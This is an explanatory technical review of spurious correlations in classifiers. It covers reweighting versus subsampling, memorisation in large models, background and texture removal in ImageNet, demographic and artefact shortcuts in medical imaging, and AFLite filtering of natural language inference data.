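The second task used CelebA, the celebrity photographs from the lipstick experiment, but the label was whether the person had blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*).

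Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained their models on a reweighted loss:

average over training examples of (1 / p) × loss

Here p is the share of the training set in the example's group. A water bird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a blond man about 117, so all four groups contribute equally to the total. The method needs group labels for the training photographs but not for new ones.

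For CelebA, the researchers trained a small image network, ResNet10, and varied its width, which sets how many features each layer computes, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed network already trained on other images and converted its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features. Each feature was a random weighted sum with negative values set to zero. They then fitted a logistic regression to these features and used the number of features as the model size.

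### Lower average error, higher worst-group error

On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set. This error rose as networks got wider and passed 60% for those large enough to fit every training photograph. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features, while no model that fitted every training photograph got below 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both tasks.

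| Training | Model size | Worst-group error, CelebA | Worst-group error, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | Small (best result) | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted | Large enough to fit all training data | Over 60% | 42.4% or more |
| Standard | Any | Over 50% | About 44% |

The last row shows that under standard training, the worst group did badly at every model size, so enlarging the model could not make its results much worse. Increasing the size cancelled the benefit of reweighting. Standard training still gave the lowest average errors, 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, both from models that fitted the training data perfectly.

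Pham and colleagues studied standard training across more kinds of network, varying depth as well as width, and found that larger models did not have higher worst-group error. For networks trained from scratch, size made almost no difference. For networks pretrained on other images, greater size helped on Waterbirds, where the 152-layer ResNet had about 18% less worst-group error than the 18-layer one. The claim that larger models rely more on spurious features should therefore be limited to models trained on a reweighted loss.

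### Memorising the exceptions

The large models made no training errors on blond men or on water birds on land, yet their test error was highest on these groups. The models must have fitted those training photographs using details that do not carry over to new ones, which the researchers call memorising.

A model that labels Waterbirds photographs by background alone gets about 240 of the 4,795 training images wrong. Under the reweighted loss, those 240 images carry half the total weight, so the background rule scores no better than guessing. A small model cannot correct them one by one, so it has to learn a rule that works in all four groups, which means using the bird. A large model can keep the background rule and fit each exception through incidental details of that photograph, which brings its training loss close to zero however heavily the exceptions are weighted.

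A large model could instead use the bird's shape and memorise the photographs in which it misreads the shape. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the choice depends on which option requires less memorising. They formalise this with a linear classifier that has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so the classifier can fit a single example by adding weight along that example's noise without changing its other predictions.

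Every memorised example adds to the sum of squared weights, and a classifier trained to the limit ends up with the smallest sum that fits the data. The researchers compared the two kinds of solution:

using the spurious feature: sum of squares ≤ A + B × (number of exceptions)

using the core feature: sum of squares ≥ C × (number of training examples)

A, B and C are positive numbers that do not grow with the training set. Because the core feature is noisy, some fixed fraction of all examples needs memorising, so the second sum grows with the whole training set. If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious solution is smaller and the classifier uses it. The theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a sufficiently large model, compared with less than a quarter for a model with no noise features. It assumes at least 2,000 ordinary examples for each exception, compared with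 19 in Waterbirds. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not predict the size of the effect on photographs.

### The simulation and the removal test

The simulation had more realistic proportions, with 3,000 training points and a spurious attribute that matched the label in 90% of them. Each point consisted of 200 numbers. Half were core features, scattered around the label (+1 or −1) with a variance of 100, and half were spurious features, scattered around the attribute with a variance of only 1.

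With these settings, the average of the 100 core features has the wrong sign for about 16% of points, while the average of the spurious features reveals the attribute almost perfectly. A model that follows the spurious features therefore has to memorise the 300 exceptions, and one that follows the core features has to memorise about 480 points. This estimate is rough because the classifier also has to keep every point a fixed distance from the boundary. The results are consistent with it. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, and the large models levelled off at around 55%.

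The effect depended on two quantities. The first was the majority share, the fraction of points whose attribute matches the label. When the researchers lowered it from 90% to 50%, the large models beat every small model on the worst group. The second was how informative the spurious features were relative to the core features, measured as the variance of the core features divided by that of the spurious ones. This ratio was 100 in the main simulation. Small models did better than large ones on the worst group only when the ratio was at least 1, and raising it hurt the large models but barely affected the small ones.

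To test removal, the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero. A large model then performed best on the worst group. The test was well designed because it removed only the information about the attribute. The noise stayed in the input, so the model could memorise as easily as before. Memorising was therefore harmless without a spurious feature. However, the researchers ran this test only on simulated data, so wiping the backgrounds from the bird photographs might not have the same result.

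The simulation's core feature is also much noisier than its spurious one. The researchers acknowledge that this may not be true elsewhere, and it seems wrong for Waterbirds, where the species determines the label. They suggest that a large model might also avoid a reliable core feature if using it required a more complex rule.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) tested such a case using data like those of Puli and colleagues, with a perfect core feature and a larger-scale spurious feature that was right 90% of the time. With example-specific noise, a linear model again memorised the exceptions. Without the noise, it first learned the spurious feature, but the exceptions then made it shift to the core feature, and it classified new examples correctly. The memorisation account therefore does not depend on a noisy core feature.

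Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorisation in Waterbirds. They estimated that a network's prediction for a training photograph depended more on that photograph being in the training set when the bird was on the wrong background, as the account predicts. They then designed a training method to counteract memorisation. Two auxiliary networks each train on one half of the training set and predict the labels of the other half, which they cannot have memorised. The main network's loss is higher on the examples that these predictions get wrong, which are mostly exceptions to the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% under standard training to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%.

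### Why deleting photographs works where reweighting fails

If the majority share drives the effect, reducing that share should help. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest (subsampling), which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set, about 5,500 photographs. With subsampling, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for the best small network, which was trained on all the photographs with reweighting.

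Reweighting does much worse than discarding examples, even though it seems to balance the data equally well while keeping all of it. This is because a weight multiplies an example's loss, and a model that fits every example can bring all the losses so close to zero that even a weight of 86 makes little difference. For linear classifiers, training converges to exactly the same max-margin solution with or without weights. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) explains that positive weights do not change which training examples are the support vectors, the ones that determine the position of the boundary.

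Subsampling changes the solution because it removes examples that the model would otherwise have to fit. In the balanced set, half of the photographs contradict the background rule, so a model that used the background would have to memorise half of the data. Using the bird now requires less memorising.

Reweighting can work if something stops the model from fitting every training example. A strong penalty on the model's squared weights does this, and it lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models in all three datasets but raised their average error. The penalty did not fix standard training, because it helps by letting the example weights take effect, and standard training has none. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* found that the benefit of reweighting sometimes faded over long training runs, while the benefit of subsampling lasted better. It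 also suggests that if a few per cent of the data is enough, the benchmark tasks may be too easy.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* A max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes, and a larger sample contains more extreme points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.2 for the largest of 50. With 1,000 examples of one class and 50 of the other, the boundary therefore moves about half a standard deviation towards the smaller class. Unequal groups within the classes tilt the boundary in a similar way. Equal sample sizes restore the symmetry. Chaudhuri and colleagues also proved that discarding examples makes no difference for data without tails, such as numbers spread evenly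 over a fixed range. Both explanations could apply to the same dataset, since one concerns how many examples contradict the spurious feature and the other concerns how far the examples spread.

### How the same removal can lower average accuracy

Khani and Liang found that removing a spurious feature can lower average accuracy in an overparameterised regression. This is consistent with the removal test, which measured accuracy on the worst group. A simple calculation shows that removing the feature also lowers the best possible average accuracy in that test's simulation.

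The best predictor for data with a 90% majority follows the spurious attribute unless the core features strongly contradict it. Removing the spurious features leaves the predictor with only the core features to use.

| Lowest average error possible in the simulation | With spurious features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 7% | 16% |
| Worst-group error of the same predictor | 54% | 16% |

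Removal more than doubles the average error and cuts the worst-group error by more than two thirds. The large models with standard training came close to the middle column, with an average error of 9.0% at best and a worst-group error above 48%. Those models performed nearly as well as possible for someone who cares only about average error and whose future data will have the same majority share.

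The loss in accuracy also has a different cause. In Khani and Liang's theory, the spurious feature is redundant with the core features, so the loss disappears with enough data. In the simulation, the spurious feature adds information that the noisy core features lack, so the loss would remain even with unlimited data.

The trade-off that Bombari and Mondelli proved for regression arises even though the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core features contain. The penalty on squared weights that minimises in-distribution error always leaves some reliance on the spurious feature. The proof requires that the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that there are enough training examples relative to the number of input features.

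They also put a lower limit on the out-of-distribution cost. Suppose that the test data pair core and spurious features at random, and that the predictions and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1. Let C be the covariance between a prediction on such a mismatched example and the label that originally went with its spurious feature. The mean squared error is then at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²)

A model that ignores the spurious feature has C = 0, so the lower limit on its error is zero. At C = 0.5, the error is at least 0.27.

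In an experiment with 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli altered the backgrounds so that their variation no longer followed a few dominant patterns, which made the backgrounds harder to learn. This partly removed a real spurious feature. The models relied on the backgrounds less, and their in-distribution error rose, as the theory predicts.

### Is size the cause?

The hidden penalty that Bombari and Mondelli found in very wide networks is a reason to doubt that the number of parameters itself matters much. When the network has no explicit penalty, the formula for the hidden penalty does not include the number of parameters, so making a wide enough network even wider should not increase its reliance on the spurious feature. The formula does include the activation function, the nonlinear step that the network applies to each feature. In their experiments, networks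 of the same kind relied on the spurious feature with a common activation function but hardly at all with a nearly linear one.

Training settings also affect how much a network relies on spurious features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* varied the learning rate, the size of each training step, while keeping the architecture fixed. Most of the networks trained until they fitted every example, memorising where necessary. Even so, those that took larger steps were more accurate on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. This held for several types of network on artificial image tasks, and for a larger transformer network on the worst group in CelebA.

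The proposed mechanism is a kind of automatic reweighting. Early in training, a network relies on the spurious feature and gets the exceptions wrong. Large training steps quickly make it confident in these mistakes, and the usual loss function gives confident mistakes a high loss. Suppose that 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, as in two of the tasks. If the network favours its chosen label by a margin of 1, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. If the margin is 5, they account for about 95%, and the next steps mostly correct the reliance on the spurious feature. Across several datasets, the networks in which exceptions reached the largest share of the loss were also the most accurate on the test data, a correlation that fits the mechanism. The mechanism also suggests a limit to the argument against reweighting, which applies to a linear classifier after unlimited training.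 In a deep network, extra weight on the exceptions early in training may change which features the network learns before it has memorised any examples.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* provides the strongest evidence against model size as the main cause. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the image. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like, then picks the label under which a new image is most probable. It has to model the bird as well as the background, so it must keep learning even after the background predicts the label.

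The generative image model had higher worst-group accuracy than standard training on both datasets, despite having 395 million parameters, about 15 times as many as the smallest ordinary network in the comparison. On Waterbirds, with all models trained from scratch, its worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, against 32.2% for standard training, and its in-distribution accuracy was 96.8%, against 88.8%. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 19 points higher and its in-distribution accuracy about one point lower. Enlarging the ordinary networks from 50 to 152 layers did not improve their results on Waterbirds, so their smaller size does not explain the gap.

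In a further comparison, on toxic comments, the researchers matched the two classifiers exactly in size and architecture. The generative classifier reached 61.4% on the worst group and the ordinary one 35.7%, so the training objective alone made a difference of almost 26 points. But the generative classifier's in-distribution accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%. It had avoided this usual drop on the bird photographs, where the core feature is reliable.

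## Removing backgrounds, textures and medical artefacts from images

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues could easily remove the spurious features in their simulation by replacing them with noise, which left the core features untouched. Photographs are harder to edit. Cutting a bird out of its background can clip a wing or leave a rim of water around the body, and this damage may lower the accuracy of a network trained on the edited images. Such damage seems to account for most of the accuracy lost in the best-known experiment on backgrounds.

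### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that has long been the standard test for image classifiers. They grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training and 450 test photographs. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an older outlining program. To make backgrounds without objects, they took the largest strip of each photograph outside the object's bounding rectangle and tiled it across the whole picture.

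They then recombined the objects and backgrounds. In the random version of the dataset, each object sits on a background from a randomly chosen class, so the background doesn't help predict the label. In the same-class version, the background comes from another photograph of the object's own class. A third version puts the object on plain black. The researchers trained a ResNet50 on each version and tested each model on all of them.

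| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Black backgrounds | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 63.2% | 40.5% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 61.7% | 41.6% |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 74.9% | 14.6% |
| Black backgrounds | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 84.2% | 22.6% |
| Ordinary, four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 84.1% | 43.6% |

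After training on random backgrounds, the network's accuracy hardly depended on the background. Shown backgrounds alone, it did little better than the 11.1% expected from guessing. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on images with random backgrounds and by 22 points on images where every object had a background from one particular wrong class, but fell by almost 13 points on ordinary photographs.

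Most of that loss appears to come from the cutting and pasting rather than from giving up a useful feature. The images in the same-class row serve as a control, because they were cut and pasted in the same way but their backgrounds still predict the label. Training on them lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11 points. Making the backgrounds random lowered it by less than two points more, and with 4,050 test images each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points either way. It also raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 20 points.

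Xiao and colleagues introduced the same-class version as a control for testing and did not draw this conclusion about training, but the full results in their appendix support it. The control is imperfect because the bird class covers 52 ImageNet categories, so a same-class swap can put a seabird in a forest, which removes some real information about which birds live where. The 11 points therefore overstate the damage from editing alone. Some of that damage probably came from poor outlines, which the researchers removed by hand from the test set but not from the training set.

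Deleting the background had a much worse effect than randomising it. The network trained on black backgrounds scored 84.2% on black backgrounds but only 35.9% on random ones, well below the network with ordinary training, because it had never been trained to ignore backgrounds. It had also learned a new clue, apparently the size of the object, which it could infer from the size of the filled-in area in pictures with the object removed. It classified about 23% of those pictures correctly.

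A ResNet50 trained on four times as many unedited photographs scored higher on random backgrounds than the one trained on random backgrounds. It still relied on the background, scoring 14 points lower on random backgrounds than on same-class ones. In a separate experiment, varying the training set from a quarter to four times its original size barely changed this gap. Khani and Liang's limited-data explanation may account for part of the reliance on backgrounds, but over this range more data mostly made networks better at recognising objects.

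On ordinary photographs, the background helped the network far more often than it misled it. For about 35% of test images, the network with ordinary training classified the full photograph correctly but failed when the same object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those failures must be due to the pasting rather than the loss of the original background. Backgrounds misled the network on about 3% of test images.

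Editing tools have since improved. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) cut out objects with modern segmentation models and used an inpainting model to fill the holes with plausible scenery. For each photograph, they kept the cut that left the object easy to recognise and the background uninformative about the class. During training, they pasted the objects back at random positions and varying sizes, optionally mixing in unedited photographs.

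On the full ImageNet test, ResNet50's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 78.8%. Across ten networks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 4.5, and one network trained with only basic image alterations gained 6.0. Accuracy on tests with shifted data rose by up to 19 points. These results show that cutting and pasting need not lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. They do not isolate the effect of backgrounds, because the method also varies position and size and trains the network on many more combinations than the original dataset contains.

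### Paintings in place of textures

A texture is harder to cut out than a background because it covers the object itself. Earlier findings had suggested that networks recognise objects mainly by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this by showing people and networks pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet50 chose it 22.1%. The network might have been using texture as a shortcut.

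To remove texture, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This process, called style transfer, tends to keep large shapes but replaces local patterns, so the patterns no longer predict the class. The researchers checked this with a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of stylised ones, so the repainting had removed most of the local clues.

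They then compared four ways of training a ResNet50. The last column is an error score averaged over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, so lower is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ordinary | 76.72% | 73.8 |

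Training on stylised images alone raised the share of shape-based answers from 22% to 81% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 percentage points. The true loss may be larger, because all the stylised training started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet. Some of the loss must also come from the damage that stylising does to shapes. The network's top-five accuracy was 79.0% on new stylised images and 82.6% on ordinary ones, so stylised images were harder for it to recognise even though it had trained on them.

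The claim that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy comes from the last row of the table. That row doesn't show the effect of removing textures, because the final stage of training restored them all. The network also trained for 45 passes through the combined dataset and 60 more through ImageNet, much more than the ordinary network it beat by 0.6 points. A fair comparison would give a network the same extra training on ordinary photographs alone.

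Fine-tuning also removed more than half of the improvement on damaged images. The network trained only on stylised images performed better on noise but worse on blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges, which blur destroys. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) attributes the robustness to the variety that stylising adds to the training images, and describes the shift towards shape as mostly a by-product.

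Adding stylised images to the training data helped most clearly when the networks were reused to locate objects in photographs. The network trained on both stylised and ordinary images scored 74.0 on the usual measure, and 75.1 after fine-tuning, compared with 70.7 for the network trained only on ordinary images. The network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6, even though it was 16 points worse than the ordinary network at naming objects. Locating an object depends on its outline, so a network that relies on outlines has an advantage.

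### Do networks rely on texture at all?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the premise of the stylising experiment and raise three objections to the test that used pictures with conflicting clues. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which gave a network more texture than shape to go on. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

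They instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, removed colour, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

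| Clue weakened | People | ResNet50, standard training | ResNet50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |

The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have hurt the network more. Still, the drop to 28% after shuffling is difficult to explain if the network mainly uses texture, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares, which the researchers acknowledge could confuse a network for other reasons.

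None of these networks was trained on images without texture, so the results show what trained networks rely on, not how accurate a network would be if it had never seen texture. But they affect how to interpret the 16-point loss from stylising. If networks depend on how small parts fit together, some of that loss probably came from brushstrokes distorting those parts. Stylising would then have removed useful information as well as a shortcut.

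In the same tests, networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy from smoothing than networks trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended most on colour. This makes sense because a field or a housing estate looks like a texture from above, and doctors use colour to examine skin and stained tissue. Texture and colour can be core features in these tasks, so training a network to ignore them would be a mistake.

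### Patient demographics in X-rays

In medicine, many spurious features come from the way hospitals collect images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes such correlations from those that exist in the world, like water behind water birds. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays in public datasets were taken after treatment, when a chest drain is visible. A network that learns to spot the drain is less accurate for untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Images from another hospital, with its own equipment and patients, are a natural test of whether a network has learned to recognise the disease.

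Some spurious features cannot be cut out of an image. For example, networks can infer a patient's race, sex and age from a chest X-ray far better than radiologists can, but no particular group of pixels contains this information. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the training instead of the images. Some of their methods gave more weight to particular groups of patients. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to identify the patient's group from the first network's internal representation, while the first learns to prevent this.

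They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks. They measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it (0.5 is guessing). They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of missed illness. With standard training, this gap was as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps.

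On new X-rays from the same hospital, removal seemed to reduce performance very little. For enlarged hearts, standard training left a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and the best methods closed it while keeping a similar AUC. However, AUC depends only on how a network ranks patients, and other measures got worse. When the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, fairer networks had lower average precision and F1 scores, which are more sensitive to false alarms. The reliability of the predicted probabilities also differed more between groups. Yang and colleagues warn that demanding equal error rates can also reduce performance for every group, so a smaller gap does not prove that anyone received better diagnoses.

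The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other sites in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the relationship was positive but weak.

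One reason is that using a network at a different hospital does not affect all patients equally. A network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

An adversarial method that removes demographic information from the representation still produced the smallest fairness gaps on average across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information also worked better than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. This suggests that a network can achieve equal error rates at one hospital while still using demographics, by balancing errors in a way that fails when the patients change.

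Whether to remove information about sex or race depends on the disease. Sex directly affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a network that ignored it would lose a core feature. Race may be associated with illness through income or access to care, and these associations can differ between places. Yang and colleagues leave the decision about what to remove to the people who deploy the network.

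Researchers have also tried altering the images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation made networks fairer and less able to detect race. Bias persists in newer systems, however. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could detect and missed more illness in women, younger patients and Black patients.

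### Adding artefacts to measure their harm

To avoid damaging images by cutting features out, Boland and colleagues started with ordinary medical images and added an artefact to the training images of one class. A network trained on the originals serves as the core model, and one trained on the altered images serves as the full model.

The researchers used three artefacts: faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square whose position varied. The noise imitates the effect of different scanners, and the squares imitate hospital tags and medical devices. In the main experiment, the artefact matched the diagnosis perfectly. One task was to detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays (2,914 training images), and the other was to tell malignant from benign skin lesions (1,120 training images). The table shows AUC on artefact-free images from the same source as the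 training data and from an outside source. The teacher in the last three rows is their remedy.

| Training | X-rays, same source | X-rays, other hospital | Skin, same source | Skin, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artefact | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.811 | 0.677 |
| Noise | 0.491 | 0.461 | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| Fixed square | 0.599 | 0.548 | 0.672 | 0.557 |
| Moving square | 0.704 | 0.688 | 0.745 | 0.556 |
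| Noise, with teacher | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.727 |
| Fixed square, with teacher | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.697 |
| Moving square, with teacher | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.807 | 0.666 |

On X-rays, the artefacts that were easiest to detect did the most harm. Networks trained with noise did no better than guessing, while the moving square lowered AUC by only about 0.05, both at the original source and at the other hospital. The artefacts ranked differently on the outside skin test set, but it had only 138 images, so the differences between artefacts there are unreliable.

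A network can also learn to recognise a disease and then fail to use what it has learned. The network trained with the moving square had an AUC of 0.704 on X-rays without squares, but only 0.554 on X-rays where the square appeared equally often with and without pneumothorax. The effect of noise is harder to interpret because noise also obscures the image. Even the network trained without artefacts had a lower AUC on noisy X-rays, 0.709 compared with 0.754.

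The remedy starts with a teacher network trained on 20% of the images, which were kept free of artefacts. A student network then trained on the remaining images, which included artefacts, with an extra penalty when its predictions differed from the teacher's. The penalty applied to predictions read from the networks' intermediate layers as well as to the final prediction. On X-rays with fixed squares, the student's AUC was 0.747 with this penalty and 0.640 when the penalty applied only to the final prediction.

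Students trained with a teacher performed almost as well as the network trained without artefacts, and some did slightly better at the other hospital. Most of the improvement was in patients whose images had an artefact that did not match the diagnosis. With standard training on the fixed square, the network found every case of pneumothorax where the square matched the diagnosis and none where it did not. The teacher reduced this difference from 100 percentage points to 8, but for noise it reduced the difference only to 38 points. When the noise matched the diagnosis in 75% of images, the teacher helped even less, with a difference of 36 points compared with 45 for standard training.

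The researchers balanced the artefacts in their test images, so these comparisons don't measure accuracy on new images in which the artefact still matches the diagnosis, where removal would look worst. The artefacts are also much simpler than a chest drain or a scanner's signature, and a perfect match with the diagnosis is an extreme case.

The method still requires someone to find clean images, but a teacher trained on just 56 skin images noticeably reduced the student's reliance on the artefacts. How clean the images had to be depended on the artefact. The moving square could appear in 15% of the teacher's images of pneumothorax without harming the student, but noise or a fixed square began to do harm at 5%.

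## Removing examples instead of features

A researcher can also remove whole examples from the training set and leave the rest unedited. This avoids damaging the inputs but leaves fewer of them, so accuracy can change because the spurious correlation is weaker or because the training set is smaller. Much of this work began with text, where the spurious feature is often a word that the sentence needs.

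### Labels that one sentence gives away

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, "Nobody is making music" contradicts "A man is playing a guitar on stage". The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that sees only the second should do no better than guessing, which gives about 33% accuracy.

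In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on only the second sentence of each pair in SNLI, which has 550,000 training pairs. It reached 72.0% accuracy, much better than chance, compared with 92.6% when it saw both sentences. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it reached about 60% from one sentence.

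The clues it used are called annotation artefacts, patterns that people leave in a dataset when they create it. Annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to add a negation. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 76.1% of the MultiNLI training pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the rest.

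A high score from a model that sees only one of the two sentences proves that the clues exist, but showing that a model with access to both sentences relies on them requires a test set where the clues don't lead to the right answer.

### Filtering out predictable examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes examples without anyone having to name the spurious feature. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019), and Le Bras and colleagues tested it more widely. The idea is that if a simple classifier can reliably label an example it has not trained on, the example probably contains an artefact. The method works as follows:

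1. Fine-tune a language model on a small random part of the data (10% for SNLI) and discard that part. Use the model to convert every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part, and use it to predict the labels of the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
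4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only if they score above a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied the method to questions about the order of events. It trained 20 logistic regressions and deleted the examples that scored above 0.8.

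Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI down to 182,000 pairs, a third of its size. They trained RoBERTa separately on these pairs, on the full dataset, and on a random third of it, then tested the models on datasets from other sources. One of these, HANS, contains pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", and "The lawyer slept" does not follow from "The judge near the lawyer slept".

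| Test | All pairs | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in another order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, an unbroken stretch of the first sentence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, a complete phrase of the first sentence | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Pairs that need world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Pairs with added noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

On HANS, training on the filtered third beat training on the full dataset by 6 to 18 percentage points, and training on the random third did worst, so the improvement came from the choice of examples. The last HANS result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Filtering made little difference on most of the other tests. The shortcut in HANS is the overlap between the two sentences, and AFLite reduced reliance on it without anyone having specified it. HANS is a demanding test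 because a model that sees only the second sentence cannot detect this overlap.

The best-known AFLite result is a fall in accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Le Bras and colleagues used a stricter threshold that left only 92,000 training pairs, and they filtered the evaluation pairs in the same way. The 62.6% is therefore the model's accuracy on the less predictable pairs that remained. The comparison doesn't show how much filtering lowers accuracy on the original test, because it leaves out the filtered model's score there. A model trained on a random 92,000 pairs still scored 88.3% on the original test.

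Human accuracy also fell on the pairs that remained after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Some of the deleted pairs must therefore have been easy because they were clear, not because they contained an artefact. AFLite cannot distinguish these two kinds of pair because its score measures only how predictable the label is.

### Balancing groups

Subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest, removes the correlation directly but requires labels for the spurious feature. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* tested subsampling on four datasets. The first column below is calculated from the paper's group counts.

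| Dataset | Share of training data removed | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 97% | 79.7% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | 96% | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 81% | 61.3% | 71.8% |

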